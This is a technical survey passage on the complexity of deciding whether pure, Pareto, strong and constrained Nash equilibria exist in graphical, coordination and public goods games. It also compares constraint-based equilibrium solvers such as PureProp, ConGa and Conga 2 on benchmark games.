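Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010), in *Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries*, study players who cannot tell their neighbours apart and care only about how many choose each action. They distinguish four types of game, depending on whether a player counts herself along with her neighbours and whether everyone has the same payoff function. The last column lists restrictions under which deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is still NP-complete with two actions per player.

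| Type | Counts herself with her neighbours? | Same payoff function for all? | Still NP-complete with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | no | not necessarily | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Symmetric | no | yes | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Self-anonymous | yes | not necessarily | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Self-symmetric | yes | yes | 2 neighbours, 3 payoff values, or 4 neighbours, 2 payoff values |

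The hardness proofs build Boolean circuits out of players. In the self-symmetric case with three payoff values, a player gets 0, 1, 2 or 0 when zero, one, two or three players among herself and her two neighbours choose 1. If both neighbours play 1, she gets 2 for playing 0 and 0 for playing 1. In every other case she does better with 1, so she computes NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. NAND gates alone can build any circuit. The proof must also use the same payoff function to build the circuit's inputs and a group of players that has no stable outcome unless the circuit outputs "true".

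Self-symmetric games with two payoff values and at most three neighbours are easy, and one case shows how games differ from CSPs. Suppose each player has two neighbours and gets 0 if all three play the same action and 1 otherwise. A player who gets 0 can gain by switching, so the pure equilibria are the solutions of a CSP in which every constraint requires that its three variables not all be equal. Such CSPs are NP-complete in general, but here every variable has a constraint of its own.

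Brandt and colleagues proved that these games have a pure equilibrium exactly when every player is on a directed cycle of even length or is influenced, directly or through other players, by a player on one. An equilibrium implies this because each player then has a neighbour who plays the other action. A path that starts at any player and keeps moving to such a neighbour eventually returns to a player it has already visited, which closes a cycle. The actions alternate along this cycle, so its length is even.

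Conversely, we can build an equilibrium by alternating 0 and 1 around an even cycle. Each remaining player with a neighbour who already has an action then takes the opposite action. If any players are left, we repeat this with another even cycle. An algorithm by Robertson, Seymour and Thomas finds even directed cycles in polynomial time, so the whole test also runs in polynomial time.

The smallest such game without an equilibrium has seven players. The scopes of its constraints are the lines of the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven three-point lines, with any two lines meeting at one point. Every assignment of 0 and 1 to the points leaves some line with three equal values.

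Two easy payoff functions can become hard when a game contains both. If the payoffs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, each player wants an odd number of the players she counts to choose 1, which is a linear equation. Let x and y watch each other, and let x also watch a while y watches b. Their constraints are then

a + x + y = 1,
b + x + y = 1.

These equations have a solution exactly when a = b. If a and b differ, x and y in effect play matching pennies. This gadget forces chosen players to play the same action, and adding players with the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 0 lets us build NAND gates. Deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete when a game can use both payoff functions, although an algorithm could handle either function alone efficiently.

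With four neighbours, one payoff function can produce both of the payoff patterns the proof needs. The function gives payoffs of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0 for counts from zero to five. The proof first constructs some players who choose 0 in every equilibrium and others who always choose 1. A player with two neighbours who always choose 0 can only see counts from zero to three, so her payoffs are 0, 1, 0 and 1. If two of her neighbours always choose 1 instead, she sees counts from two to five, and her payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

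The result also implies that a certain satisfiability problem stays NP-complete when every variable has its own clause. In this problem, each clause has five variables, and one, three or four of them must be true. Brandt and colleagues left open which other satisfiability problems stay hard under this condition, and how hard it is to decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists in self-symmetric games with larger odd numbers of neighbours.

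Symmetric graphical games with two actions also reverse the usual order of difficulty between pure and mixed equilibria. They always have a mixed equilibrium in which every player uses the same probabilities, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, but deciding whether they have a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

### Coordination games

In a coordination game on a graph, each player chooses a colour from her own list and gets 1 for every neighbour who chooses the same colour. If all influence is mutual, a pure equilibrium always exists, because a player who gains by switching also increases the total number of matching pairs, so switching must eventually stop. This argument fails with one-way influence, because her switch may reduce the payoffs of players whose choices do not affect her own payoff.

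*Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* proves that directed games with only two colours always have an equilibrium. As with the monotone functions, we can start by giving red to every player who has it on her list, then let players switch to blue whenever they gain, and nobody who switches wants to switch back. In *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, Simon and Wojtczak (2017) use a linear-time version of this procedure and apply it to equilibria in which certain players must choose a given colour.

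Three colours are enough to rebuild the ring of three players who each want to differ. Suppose for now that some matches are worth more than others. Each player in the ring can choose her own favourite colour, which gives her a bonus of 1, or the previous player's favourite, which gives her 2 if the previous player also chooses it.

| Player | Favourite colour | Other colour | Chooses the other colour when |
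|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | player 3 plays b |
| 2 | c | a | player 1 plays a |
| 3 | b | c | player 2 plays c |

Each player chooses her favourite exactly when the previous player does not. If we write 1 for "plays her favourite" and 0 for "does not", these conditions are the three equations with no solution. The version without weights or bonuses has nine players: the three ring players, three who copy them and so double each ring player's influence on the next, and three who each have only one colour available and replace the bonuses.

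The proof that the problem is NP-complete for directed coordination games gives every clause a ring like this. The player for each variable in the clause influences one ring player with weight 4. If the variable's value makes the clause true, that ring player does best by matching the value, whatever the rest of the ring does. This breaks the cycle, so the other ring players can reach a stable set of choices.

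The result also applies to polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate two-player games. Coordination games are a special case in which each of these payoffs is 0 or 1. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) concludes that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure Nash equilibrium is strongly NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-complete even without very large numbers in the input.

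### Public goods games

In a public goods game on a network, each player decides whether to produce a good, such as vaccination, that also benefits the players she influences. In the simplest model, all players have the same costs and benefits, and none is ever indifferent between producing and abstaining. A best-response pattern then describes the whole payoff function by listing a player's best response to 0, 1, 2, … producing neighbours, with 1 for producing and 0 for abstaining. The best-shot pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, … describes players who produce exactly when no neighbour does.

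Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, classified all these patterns for directed networks. There are three easy kinds:

- If the pattern starts with 0, nobody producing is an equilibrium.
- If the pattern is 1, 1, 1, …, everybody producing is an equilibrium.
- If the pattern alternates forever, as 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the equilibria are the solutions of linear equations modulo 2.

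The problem is NP-complete for every other pattern. The proof for best-shot games reduces from 3SAT. For each variable, two players influence each other, so exactly one of them produces, and a path of further players passes the choice on. For each clause, the players for its three literals influence an intermediate player, who influences a checker. The intermediate player produces only if none of the three does, so the checker produces exactly when at least one literal is true.

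The checker also influences one member of a ring of three. If she does not produce, each ring player wants to differ from the previous one, and the ring has no stable outcome. If she produces, the ring has a stable outcome in which the player she influences abstains, the next one produces and the last one abstains. The ring plays the same role as matching pennies in other reductions.

For other patterns, Papadimitriou and Peng use nearly the same network but start from different versions of satisfiability. In some versions, the ring settles only if the three literals are not all equal, and in others only if exactly one is true. They also add players whom nobody influences and who therefore always produce. If k of them influence everyone else, the remaining players in effect start k places later in the pattern.

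On undirected networks, by contrast, best-shot games always have an equilibrium, because we can keep adding producers who are not neighbours of each other until no more can be added. In *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, Gilboa and Nisan (2022) found the first NP-complete patterns for undirected networks and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for another pattern, 1, 1, 0, 0, ….

Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, then proved that every game whose pattern is ones followed by zeros has an equilibrium. This holds even if players have different thresholds, where player i produces if fewer than kᵢ of her neighbours do. Their proof turns the game into a congestion game, whose potential is the number of edges between two producers plus kᵢ − ½ for every player i who abstains. If player i has d producing neighbours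 and starts producing, the potential changes by d − (kᵢ − ½), which is negative exactly when she gains. Every improving switch therefore lowers the potential by at least ½, and the players reach an equilibrium after polynomially many switches.

*A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2023) completed the classification for finite patterns, those with finitely many ones. The problem is NP-complete for every finite pattern that is not monotone. For patterns that start with 0, nobody producing is always an equilibrium, so the question is whether there is also an equilibrium in which somebody produces. The table compares some patterns that start with 1.

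| Pattern | Directed networks | Undirected networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | NP-complete | always an equilibrium |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, … | NP-complete | always an equilibrium |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last two patterns differ only when a player has at least four producing neighbours. Gilboa gives the example of a chain of four triangles, each sharing one corner with the next. Every player has two or four neighbours, so under the pattern that alternates forever, it is an equilibrium for everyone to produce. Under the pattern that stops alternating, the three players at the shared corners want to abstain when all four of their neighbours produce, and the network has no equilibrium. The classification of infinite patterns on undirected networks, and of games in which players can be indifferent, remained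 open.

*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which a player who buys the good can share it with only k of the players she influences, and she chooses which ones. An online subscription with a limited number of users works this way. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for k = 1. If the network is strongly connected, meaning that every player can reach every other along arcs, the case k = 1 can be decided in polynomial time. An equilibrium then exists exactly when some group with an even number of players is strongly connected by its own arcs. For every k of at least 2, the problem is NP-complete even on strongly connected networks.

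## Pareto, strong and constrained equilibria

A game can have many pure equilibria, and some may be better than others for every player. All of them are solutions of the CSP, so finding a good one requires extra conditions. A condition on one player's action or payoff is easy to add, because it only removes entries from a list of allowed combinations that the CSP already contains. Conditions that compare whole joint strategies, or that rule out profitable deviations by coalitions, can make the problem harder.

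### Two stricter kinds of equilibrium

Gottlob and colleagues study two refinements. A Pareto equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium such that no other pure Nash equilibrium gives every player a strictly higher payoff. A strong equilibrium is a joint strategy where no coalition of one or more players can change their actions together so that each member gets a strictly higher payoff while the other players' actions stay the same.

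Every strong equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, because a coalition can have a single member. It is also a Pareto equilibrium, because otherwise the coalition of all players could move to a better equilibrium.

In FRIENDS, the two equilibria that give everyone a payoff of 2 are strong, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. The two that give everyone 1 are neither strong nor Pareto, and even a coalition of two players can do better by deviating together. If Frank and Pauline both switch from the opera to the movie, each goes from 1 to 2, although neither would gain by switching alone. Robert is then with Frank and drops to 0, but his loss does not matter because he is not in the coalition.

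The prisoner's dilemma has a Pareto equilibrium but no strong equilibrium. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always the better reply, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to defect. It is a Pareto equilibrium because there is no other equilibrium to compare it with. It is not strong because the players could both switch to cooperating and get 3 each.

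Economists usually call a joint strategy Pareto efficient if no other joint strategy, equilibrium or not, makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not Pareto efficient. In *A comparison of the notions of optimality in soft constraints*, Apt, Rossi and Venable (2008) use this stricter standard to relate games to soft constraints, which grade combinations of values instead of only allowing or forbidding them. They show that for a large class of soft constraint problems, including those that add up weights, every optimal solution corresponds to a Pareto efficient Nash equilibrium.

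### Recognising a Pareto equilibrium

A game has a Pareto equilibrium exactly when it has a pure equilibrium. Starting from any pure equilibrium, we keep moving to another that gives every player a higher payoff, until none exists. The total payoff rises with every move, so the process must end at a Pareto equilibrium. Deciding whether a Pareto equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete in the same cases as before.

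Checking whether a joint strategy is a Pareto or strong equilibrium is harder than checking whether it is an ordinary one. A single better equilibrium is a short proof that a given equilibrium is not Pareto, which puts the Pareto check in coNP, but there is no obvious short proof that an equilibrium is Pareto. Gottlob and colleagues show in Theorem 3.6 that both checks are coNP-complete, even if the joint strategy is known to be a pure equilibrium and the game has three neighbours per player and a fixed number of actions.

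The proof starts from a formula that is true if at least one of its terms is true, where a term is a list of literals that must all hold. Such a formula is easy to satisfy, since making one term true is enough, but deciding whether every assignment satisfies it is coNP-complete.

The game has a player for each variable and each term. A binary tree of players who act as OR gates sits above the term players, with a player called the challenger at the top. Term and tree players get a payoff of 1 for computing correctly. They can also play an action w, which gives them 2 if all their neighbours in the tree play w and, for a term player, if the term is also false. The challenger gets 2 for w if a player below her plays w, or if both players below her report "false". Variable players get 2 if a neighbouring term player plays w, and 1 otherwise.

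A satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in which everyone computes correctly and gets 1. If another assignment makes the formula false, the variable players can choose it while everyone else plays w. This is a better equilibrium, because everyone gets 2, the maximum. The first equilibrium is therefore Pareto exactly when every assignment satisfies the formula. It is strong under the same condition, because no coalition can gain unless every player in the tree plays w, which requires every term to be false.

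### Pareto equilibria of acyclic games

The two-pass method can also find a Pareto equilibrium in polynomial time for the acyclic games it solves in polynomial time (Theorem 4.6). After both passes, every combination left at the root belongs to some equilibrium. The algorithm chooses one that gives the root's player the highest payoff and extends it down the tree. No equilibrium gives that player a higher payoff, so none can be strictly better for everyone. In FRIENDS, with Frank's list at the root, mmo gives him a payoff of 2 and oom gives him 1, so the algorithm chooses mmo.

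The published procedure also chooses a combination with the highest payoff at each lower node, but the proof requires this only at the root. Choosing at the root is enough because the definition of Pareto is weak, excluding an equilibrium only if another is strictly better for every player. Suppose one equilibrium gives the root's player a payoff of 5 and everyone else 0, and another gives her 5 and everyone else 4. The first still counts as Pareto because the second is not better for her.

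Checking whether an equilibrium is Pareto is also easy for acyclic games. A better equilibrium is a solution of the CSP that gives every player a higher payoff than the given one. Each payoff depends only on the actions of the players in one scope, so the algorithm can delete every combination whose payoff is too low and then run the upward pass. For the FRIENDS equilibria with payoff 1, this leaves four combinations in Frank's list, two in George's, and one each in Pauline's, Robert's and Mary's. The combination mmo remains at the root, so a better equilibrium exists. The coNP-hardness of checking therefore comes from games whose scopes overlap in complicated ways.

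A game may have exponentially many equilibria, of which only a few are Pareto. Gottlob and colleagues point out that the filtered join tree offers no easy way to list only the Pareto equilibria.

### Why strong equilibria are harder

A game has a strong equilibrium if there exists a joint strategy where, for every coalition and every change of its members' actions, at least one member does not gain. Problems of this "there exists, for every" form make up Σ₂P, the class that also appeared with games given by circuits. Even after guessing the joint strategy, an algorithm must solve a coNP-complete problem to check it. Theorem 3.7 shows that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is Σ₂P-complete, even with three neighbours per player and a fixed number of actions.

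The reduction starts from quantified formulas, which are true when some values of the variables X₁, X₂, … make an inner formula true for all values of Y₁, Y₂, …. Such values of the X variables are called a witness. With one variable of each kind, (X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ ¬Y) has the witness "X is true", while (X ∧ Y) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y) has none, because for either value of X some value of Y makes the formula false.

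The idea is easiest to see in the game for Theorem 3.8. This game adapts the earlier tree-shaped game with players T and H. As before, T plays s ("satisfied") or u ("unsatisfied"), and H gets 1 only for answering s with g or u with b. The players for the X variables always get 1, and those for the Y variables get 1 if T plays s and 2 if T plays u. T's payoffs are as follows.

| T plays | H plays | T's payoff if the formula is true | T's payoff if it is false |
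|---|---|---|---|
| s | g | 1 | 0 |
| u | g | 0 | 2 |
| u | b | 0 | 0 |
| s | b | 1 | 1 |

If the formula is false, T or H can always gain by switching. So in every pure equilibrium the formula is true, T plays s, H plays g and everyone gets 1. A coalition can improve on this only if T switches to u and the formula becomes false. The X players and H can never get more than 1, so they never join, and the Y players have to make the formula false by themselves. The equilibrium is therefore strong exactly when the values of the X variables are a witness, since those are the values for which the Y players cannot do so.

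For the formula (X ∧ Y) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y), the game has two pure equilibria, one with both variables true and one with both false. In either equilibrium, if Y's player changes her value and T switches to u, both their payoffs rise from 1 to 2, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

This graph is a star and each player has two actions, so the problem stays Σ₂P-complete for acyclic games if a program computes the payoffs. To get short payoff tables for Theorem 3.7, the proof replaces T with the tree of term and tree players from Theorem 3.6. That construction has an unwanted strong equilibrium whenever some assignment makes the formula false, because all the players can then choose w.

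The proof removes equilibria containing w by adding a "duplicator", who wants to match the challenger's action. The challenger can now play w or another action, u. Either gives her a payoff of 2 when the tree indicates failure, but only if the duplicator plays a different action. One of the two can then always gain by switching, as in matching pennies, so no equilibrium contains w. The challenger can still join a coalition by switching to w, because the duplicator's action stays fixed while the coalition moves. The definition requires only that every member gains, even if the new joint strategy is unstable.

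### Coalitions in acyclic games

For acyclic games with short lists, checking whether a joint strategy is a strong equilibrium takes polynomial time (Lemma 4.7). The algorithm searches for a coalition whose members would all gain by changing their actions, which is a CSP with the same scopes as the original. Each player's constraint allows a combination of actions if she keeps her old action, or if she changes it and gets more than before. The players who change form the coalition. To ensure that the coalition is not empty, the algorithm forces one player to take one new action, solves the CSP, and repeats this for every player and new action.

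Suppose a FRIENDS equilibrium gives every player a payoff of 1, and we test whether it is strong by forcing Pauline to go to the movie. She gains only if Frank goes too. Frank then gets 2 whatever Robert does, and the other three players can keep their actions, so the CSP has a solution and the equilibrium is not strong.

The published procedure for this lemma considers only combinations of actions from the Nash constraints, which is too restrictive. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is missing from both players' Nash constraints because cooperating is never a best response, so the procedure would wrongly accept mutual defection as a strong equilibrium. The lemma holds if the procedure uses all combinations of actions.

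Deciding whether an acyclic game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, even for games in graphical form with three neighbours per player (Theorem 4.8). The problem is in NP because, for an acyclic game, an algorithm can check a guessed joint strategy in polynomial time. It remains hard because a joint strategy is a strong equilibrium when the coalition CSP has no solution, and whether a solution exists can depend on choices made far apart in the game.

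The proof turns each clause of a formula into a player at a leaf of a binary tree, who names one of the clause's literals. Two leaves conflict if one names a variable and the other names its negation, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the clause players can avoid all conflicts. The inner players get 1 for playing "okay". If two leaves conflict, the inner players on the paths from those leaves up to their lowest common ancestor can instead report the conflict together, and each gets 2. With eight clauses, this can take five players, none of whom would gain if another refused. A strong equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

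The published payoffs need a small correction. Under them, a player who reports one side of a conflict must have a parent who also reports it, except for the root, which has no parent. The players on a single path from the root to any leaf could therefore gain without a conflict. Setting the root's payoff to 0 when it reports only one side fixes this.

The number of actions in this construction grows with the formula, since each inner player has three actions per variable. If the numbers of actions and neighbours are fixed, an algorithm can decide existence on acyclic games in polynomial time. For each combination of actions in a scope, it records which sets of deviations by those players could still succeed, given some choice of actions further down the tree. Four players with two actions each have 16 combinations, so there are at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of them. The algorithm also records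 whether anyone has deviated yet, which increases this number, but the number still does not depend on the size of the game. It becomes unmanageable when players have many actions.

### Fixed actions and payoff guarantees

A constrained equilibrium is an equilibrium that also meets stated requirements, such as a minimum payoff for certain players. Greco and Scarcello (2009), in *On the complexity of constrained Nash equilibria in graphical games*, analyse such requirements for pure and mixed strategies. For pure strategies, they identify restrictions on the interactions between players and the requirements that allow polynomial-time and highly parallel algorithms. Simon and Wojtczak credit them with a polynomial-time method for graphical games of bounded treewidth.

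The CSP shows why such methods are possible. Fixing a player's action constrains one variable, and guaranteeing her a minimum payoff constrains only the variables in her own scope, because her payoff depends on no others. If Mary must get at least 2 in FRIENDS, we remove from her list the combination in which she and Robert go to the movie, and only the two better equilibria remain. If Frank must go to the opera instead, only the other two remain. Neither requirement adds an edge to the hypergraph, so the algorithms for bounded hypertree width still work.

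Requirements undo the advantage of one-way influence. Without them, every game on an acyclic directed graph has a pure equilibrium. But suppose the players are the inputs and gates of a Boolean circuit, and the output player must play "true". An equilibrium that meets this requirement exists exactly when some input makes the circuit output "true", and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. The output player is a sink, but an algorithm can no longer remove her or the players who influence her.

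### Total welfare

A requirement that all players' payoffs add up to at least some number involves every player. Writing it as an ordinary constraint would mean listing all the joint strategies that reach the total, and this list can be exponentially long. An algorithm for acyclic games can avoid the list by adding up partial sums along the join tree.

*A Distributed Algorithm for Optimising over Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Chapman, Farinelli and colleagues, 2010) does this by passing messages between players. A player contributes her payoff if she plays a best response and minus infinity if she does not, so the algorithm never selects a joint strategy that is not an equilibrium. Each message gives the highest total available in one part of the game. The calculation at Frank's node in FRIENDS is as follows.

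| Combination at the root | Frank | Pauline | Robert and Mary | George | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmo | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| oom | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The largest total payoff in any equilibrium is 10, so some equilibrium has a total of at least 8, but none has a total of at least 11. An equilibrium with the largest total is also a better choice than an arbitrary Pareto equilibrium, because no other equilibrium gives some players more without giving anyone less.

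The method also handles the product of the payoffs and the smallest payoff. It is only approximate on games with cycles. Chapman and colleagues report that in tests it found the best equilibrium more than 82% of the time and otherwise came within 2% of the best value on average.

Deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of exactly k can be much harder than deciding whether one has a total of at least k. Suppose the players come in separate pairs. The first player in pair i always gets 0, and the second gets aᵢ if the first plays 1, and 0 otherwise. No player can affect her own payoff, so every joint strategy is an equilibrium. An equilibrium with total k therefore exists if and only if some of the amounts aᵢ add up to k. Deciding this is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. If the amounts are small whole numbers, the algorithm can keep a list of all possible totals, but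 with long binary numbers this list may be exponentially long.

### Requirements on mixed equilibria

A mixed equilibrium always exists, but there may be none that meets even a single requirement. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco and Scarcello 2012, first presented in 2005) proves that deciding whether a graphical game has a constrained mixed equilibrium is NP-hard, even with only one requirement on one player's action or payoff. The problem remains NP-hard if each player has at most two actions and three neighbours.

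Their game uses clause players, gate players and an output player E to evaluate a formula. In a mixed equilibrium, a variable player with constant payoffs could randomise, so her action would not represent a truth value. Each variable player's payoffs therefore depend on the actions of two helpers, who want to match each other. The helpers have three equilibria: both play "true", both play "false", or both choose with equal probability. In each case the variable player has only one best action. Every truth assignment corresponds to some equilibrium, but E plays "true" with certainty only if the assignment satisfies the formula.

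Greco and Scarcello then add two players who play matching pennies if E plays "false" and are indifferent if she plays "true". If the formula is unsatisfiable, both new players must choose each action with equal probability in every equilibrium. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which at least one of a given group of players does not choose uniformly at random. It is also NP-hard to decide, given one equilibrium, whether there is another in which some member of the group plays differently.

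A mixed Pareto equilibrium always exists, but checking whether a given strategy profile is a Pareto equilibrium is coNP-hard with two actions and four neighbours per player. The proof multiplies every other player's payoff by a constant when player E plays "true". This does not change anyone's best responses, but if the constant is large enough, an equilibrium that satisfies the formula is better for everyone. The paper gives the same bound for checking strong equilibria, and states that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂P-hard with two actions and five neighbours per player.

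These results show only that the problems are at least this hard. They do not place the problems in NP, coNP or Σ₂P, because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which an algorithm cannot guess and write down exactly.

Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2007), in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, study two-action games on trees of bounded degree. If a certain data structure describing the equilibria has polynomial size, they can find a mixed equilibrium that nearly maximises total payoff, or one that nearly meets given payoff bounds for all players.

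### Fixed colours in coordination games

Simon and Wojtczak study coordination games on directed graphs, where arcs can have different weights and a player can get a bonus for choosing a particular colour. They consider whether certain players choose given colours in at least one pure equilibrium and whether they do so in every pure equilibrium. If the players are voters, for example, these questions are whether a candidate can win and whether she is certain to.

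| Game | Possible in some equilibrium? | True in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours, all fixed players have the same one | linear time | linear time |
| Two colours, fixed players have both | NP-complete | linear time |
| Three colours, acyclic directed graph, one fixed player | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Simple directed cycle | linear time | polynomial time |
| Acyclic, each player influences at most one other, no weights | polynomial time | polynomial time |

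With two colours, the earlier procedure of starting with red and switching to blue gives the equilibrium with the most red, since a player is blue in it only if she is blue in every equilibrium. If the fixed players must all be red, it is enough to check this equilibrium. This argument does not depend on Thomas and van Leeuwen's mistaken claim that all two-action games are easy, which Simon and Wojtczak repeat as background.

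If some players must be red and others blue, checking the reddest and bluest equilibria is not enough to decide whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Players who coordinate can act as AND and OR gates, but not as NOT gates, because more blue among the others never makes red more attractive. The hardness proof therefore represents each variable and its negation by two players who can choose freely. To force them to choose different colours, it adds a gate that is red if either player is red and requires it to be red, then adds a gate that is blue if either player is blue and requires it to be blue. This completes the reduction from satisfiability, even on an acyclic graph where some equilibrium always exists.

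The last row of the table concerns graphs that become forests when we ignore arc directions. The players who influence someone then choose independently, so an algorithm can work out which colours each player may have in equilibrium. Adding weights makes the problem NP-hard, although the treewidth is still 1. For example, suppose a player watches several others who can each choose red or blue, and one more who always chooses green and whose weight is half the total weight of the others. Green is a best response for her exactly when red and blue have equal weight. Deciding whether this can happen is the NP-complete partition problem. The weights describe her payoffs much more briefly than a table would, so the polynomial-time results for graphical form do not apply.

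### Checking and existence compared

The table gives the complexity for pure strategies and games in graphical form. The last two columns also cover games of bounded hypertree width.

| Kind of equilibrium | Checking, any graph | Existence, any graph | Checking, acyclic | Existence, acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| With fixed actions or payoff guarantees | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
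| With total payoff at least k | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Pareto | coNP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Strong | coNP-complete | Σ₂P-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |

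## Solvers and random games

A solver can still be worth running on a game outside the easy classes, since many games in a hard class may be quick to decide. If the solver finishes, it gives a definite answer for that game, but its running time is a poor guide to how long it would take on games with other payoffs. Probability theory instead describes what usually happens when the payoffs are random.

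### Searching over neighbourhoods

Soni, Singh and Wellman (2007), in *Constraint Satisfaction Algorithms for Graphical Games*, use a CSP with one variable per player, whose values are whole combinations of actions for the player and her neighbours. Their algorithm, PureProp, has three phases:

1. Node consistency deletes every combination in which the player could gain more than ε by switching. If ε is 0, her Nash constraint remains.
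2. Arc consistency deletes a combination if some neighbour has no combination that agrees with it on the players they share. It repeats this until nothing changes.
3. A backtracking search picks one combination per player, starting with the shortest lists.

Arc consistency compares lists much as the two-pass method does on a join tree, but on a graph with cycles it may not determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. In a ring of five players who each want to differ from the previous one, it leaves two combinations in every list even though the game has no pure equilibrium, so the contradiction has to be found by search.

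Soni and colleagues tested PureProp on a game in which players decide whether to attend a party, depending on which acquaintances attend and on a private cost. The networks were rings, trees, grids and rings with extra chords, the largest with roughly 150 players. On rings, trees and rings with extra chords, PureProp found one approximate equilibrium in under eight seconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium, and the time grew linearly with the number of players. Soni and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for grids.

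These tests leave out the hardest part of the decision problem, proving that no equilibrium exists, because PureProp restricts strategies to a grid fine enough to guarantee an approximate one. Soni and colleagues also did not compare PureProp with another solver.

### Computing best responses on demand

If every player affects every other, each Nash constraint is as long as a full payoff table. Nguyen and Lallouet (2014), in *A Complete Solver for Constraint Games*, avoid writing these constraints out. In a constraint game, each player controls some variables, and a small constraint program defines her payoff. For example, ice cream vendors choose places along a street, and each customer goes to the vendor with the lowest sum of price and distance. The game can also forbid some joint strategies, such as two vendors choosing the same place.

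Nguyen and Lallouet's solver, ConGa, gives the players actions in a fixed order. When everyone has an action, it checks the players in reverse order and stops at the first who could gain by switching. It saves work in three ways:

- It computes a player's best responses to the others' actions only when it needs them, then stores them. Joint strategies that differ only in her action use the same entry.
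- When an earlier player's action changes, it deletes the later players' stored entries, because they can't come up again.
- It counts the entries it has stored for a player since the earlier players last changed their actions. Once it has one for every combination of the later players' actions, it skips all her untried actions that are not in the table.

In one example, the second player has nine actions and the third has three. After trying four of the second player's actions, ConGa has already found her best response to each of the third player's actions. Only one of her five untried actions is among these responses, so ConGa checks that one and skips the other four.

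The experiments compared ConGa with Gambit, a standard game theory package that tests every joint strategy in a full payoff table, and with a program that does the same without one. All three searched for every pure equilibrium. The table gives running times in seconds on a 2.2 GHz Opteron machine with 256 GB of memory.

| Game | Gambit | Enumeration without a table | ConGa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess two thirds of the average, 4 players, 100 actions | 1,844 | 312 | 10 |
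| Traveller's dilemma, 5 players, 99 actions | out of memory | 2,028 | 446 |
| Location game, 2 players, 5,000 actions | 7,786 | 20,000 | 201 |
| Cloud computing, 8 clients, 9 machines | not applicable | 3,300 | 540 |
| Minimum effort, 30 players, 2 actions | out of memory | 423 | 503 |
| Minimum effort, 35 players, 2 actions | no table within 9,000 | 15,933 | over 20,000 |

Gambit's times exclude writing the payoff table, which took almost two and a half hours and 119 GB for the traveller's dilemma. ConGa is slower than plain enumeration when players have only two actions, because there is then little to store or skip. Many of the hardness proofs use games with two actions, so ConGa saves the least on games that are already expected to be hard in theory.

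### Pruning with guaranteed payoffs

In *Constraint Games Revisited*, Palmieri and Lallouet (2017) prune earlier in the search. Ideally, a solver would delete every action that is never a best response in the remaining search space. They prove that recognising such an action is complete for Π₂P, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂P, so their solver, Conga 2, prunes payoffs instead.

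For each player, Conga 2 estimates the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the undecided players do. In an equilibrium she must get at least this much, since otherwise she would switch to the action that guarantees it. The solver rules out lower payoffs, then uses the constraints that define her payoff to rule out actions.

In FRIENDS, nobody can guarantee more than 0 at the start, so this method deletes nothing. Once the search assigns Frank to the movie, Pauline can guarantee 2 by going there too, and Robert can guarantee 2 by going to the opera. No other action gives either of them 2, so both choices are forced. Mary can then guarantee 2 at the opera. Only George's choice is left, and either action gives an equilibrium.

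Palmieri and Lallouet compared Conga 2 with enumeration and with their own version of ConGa, again looking for all equilibria. Times are in seconds, with a limit of ten minutes.

| Game | Enumeration | ConGa | Conga 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort, 8 players, 8 actions | over 600 | 170 | 0.13 |
| Traveller's dilemma, 7 players, 7 actions | 105 | 40 | 0.07 |
| Colonel Blotto, 2 players, 4 battlefields, 13 troops each | 388 | 329 | 20 |
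| Dispersion game, 8 players, 8 actions | over 600 | 443 | over 600 |
| Threshold game on a circle of 150 players | 460 | 312 | 1.7 |
| Public goods on a complete bipartite graph, 27 players | over 600 | 54 | 0.33 |
| Road game on a complete bipartite graph, 11 players | 16 | 9 | 10 |

Conga 2 also solved a traveller's dilemma with 300 players and 300 actions, which has more than 10⁷⁴³ joint strategies, in 515 seconds. Conga 2 is slower than ConGa on the dispersion game, where guaranteed payoffs rule out little.

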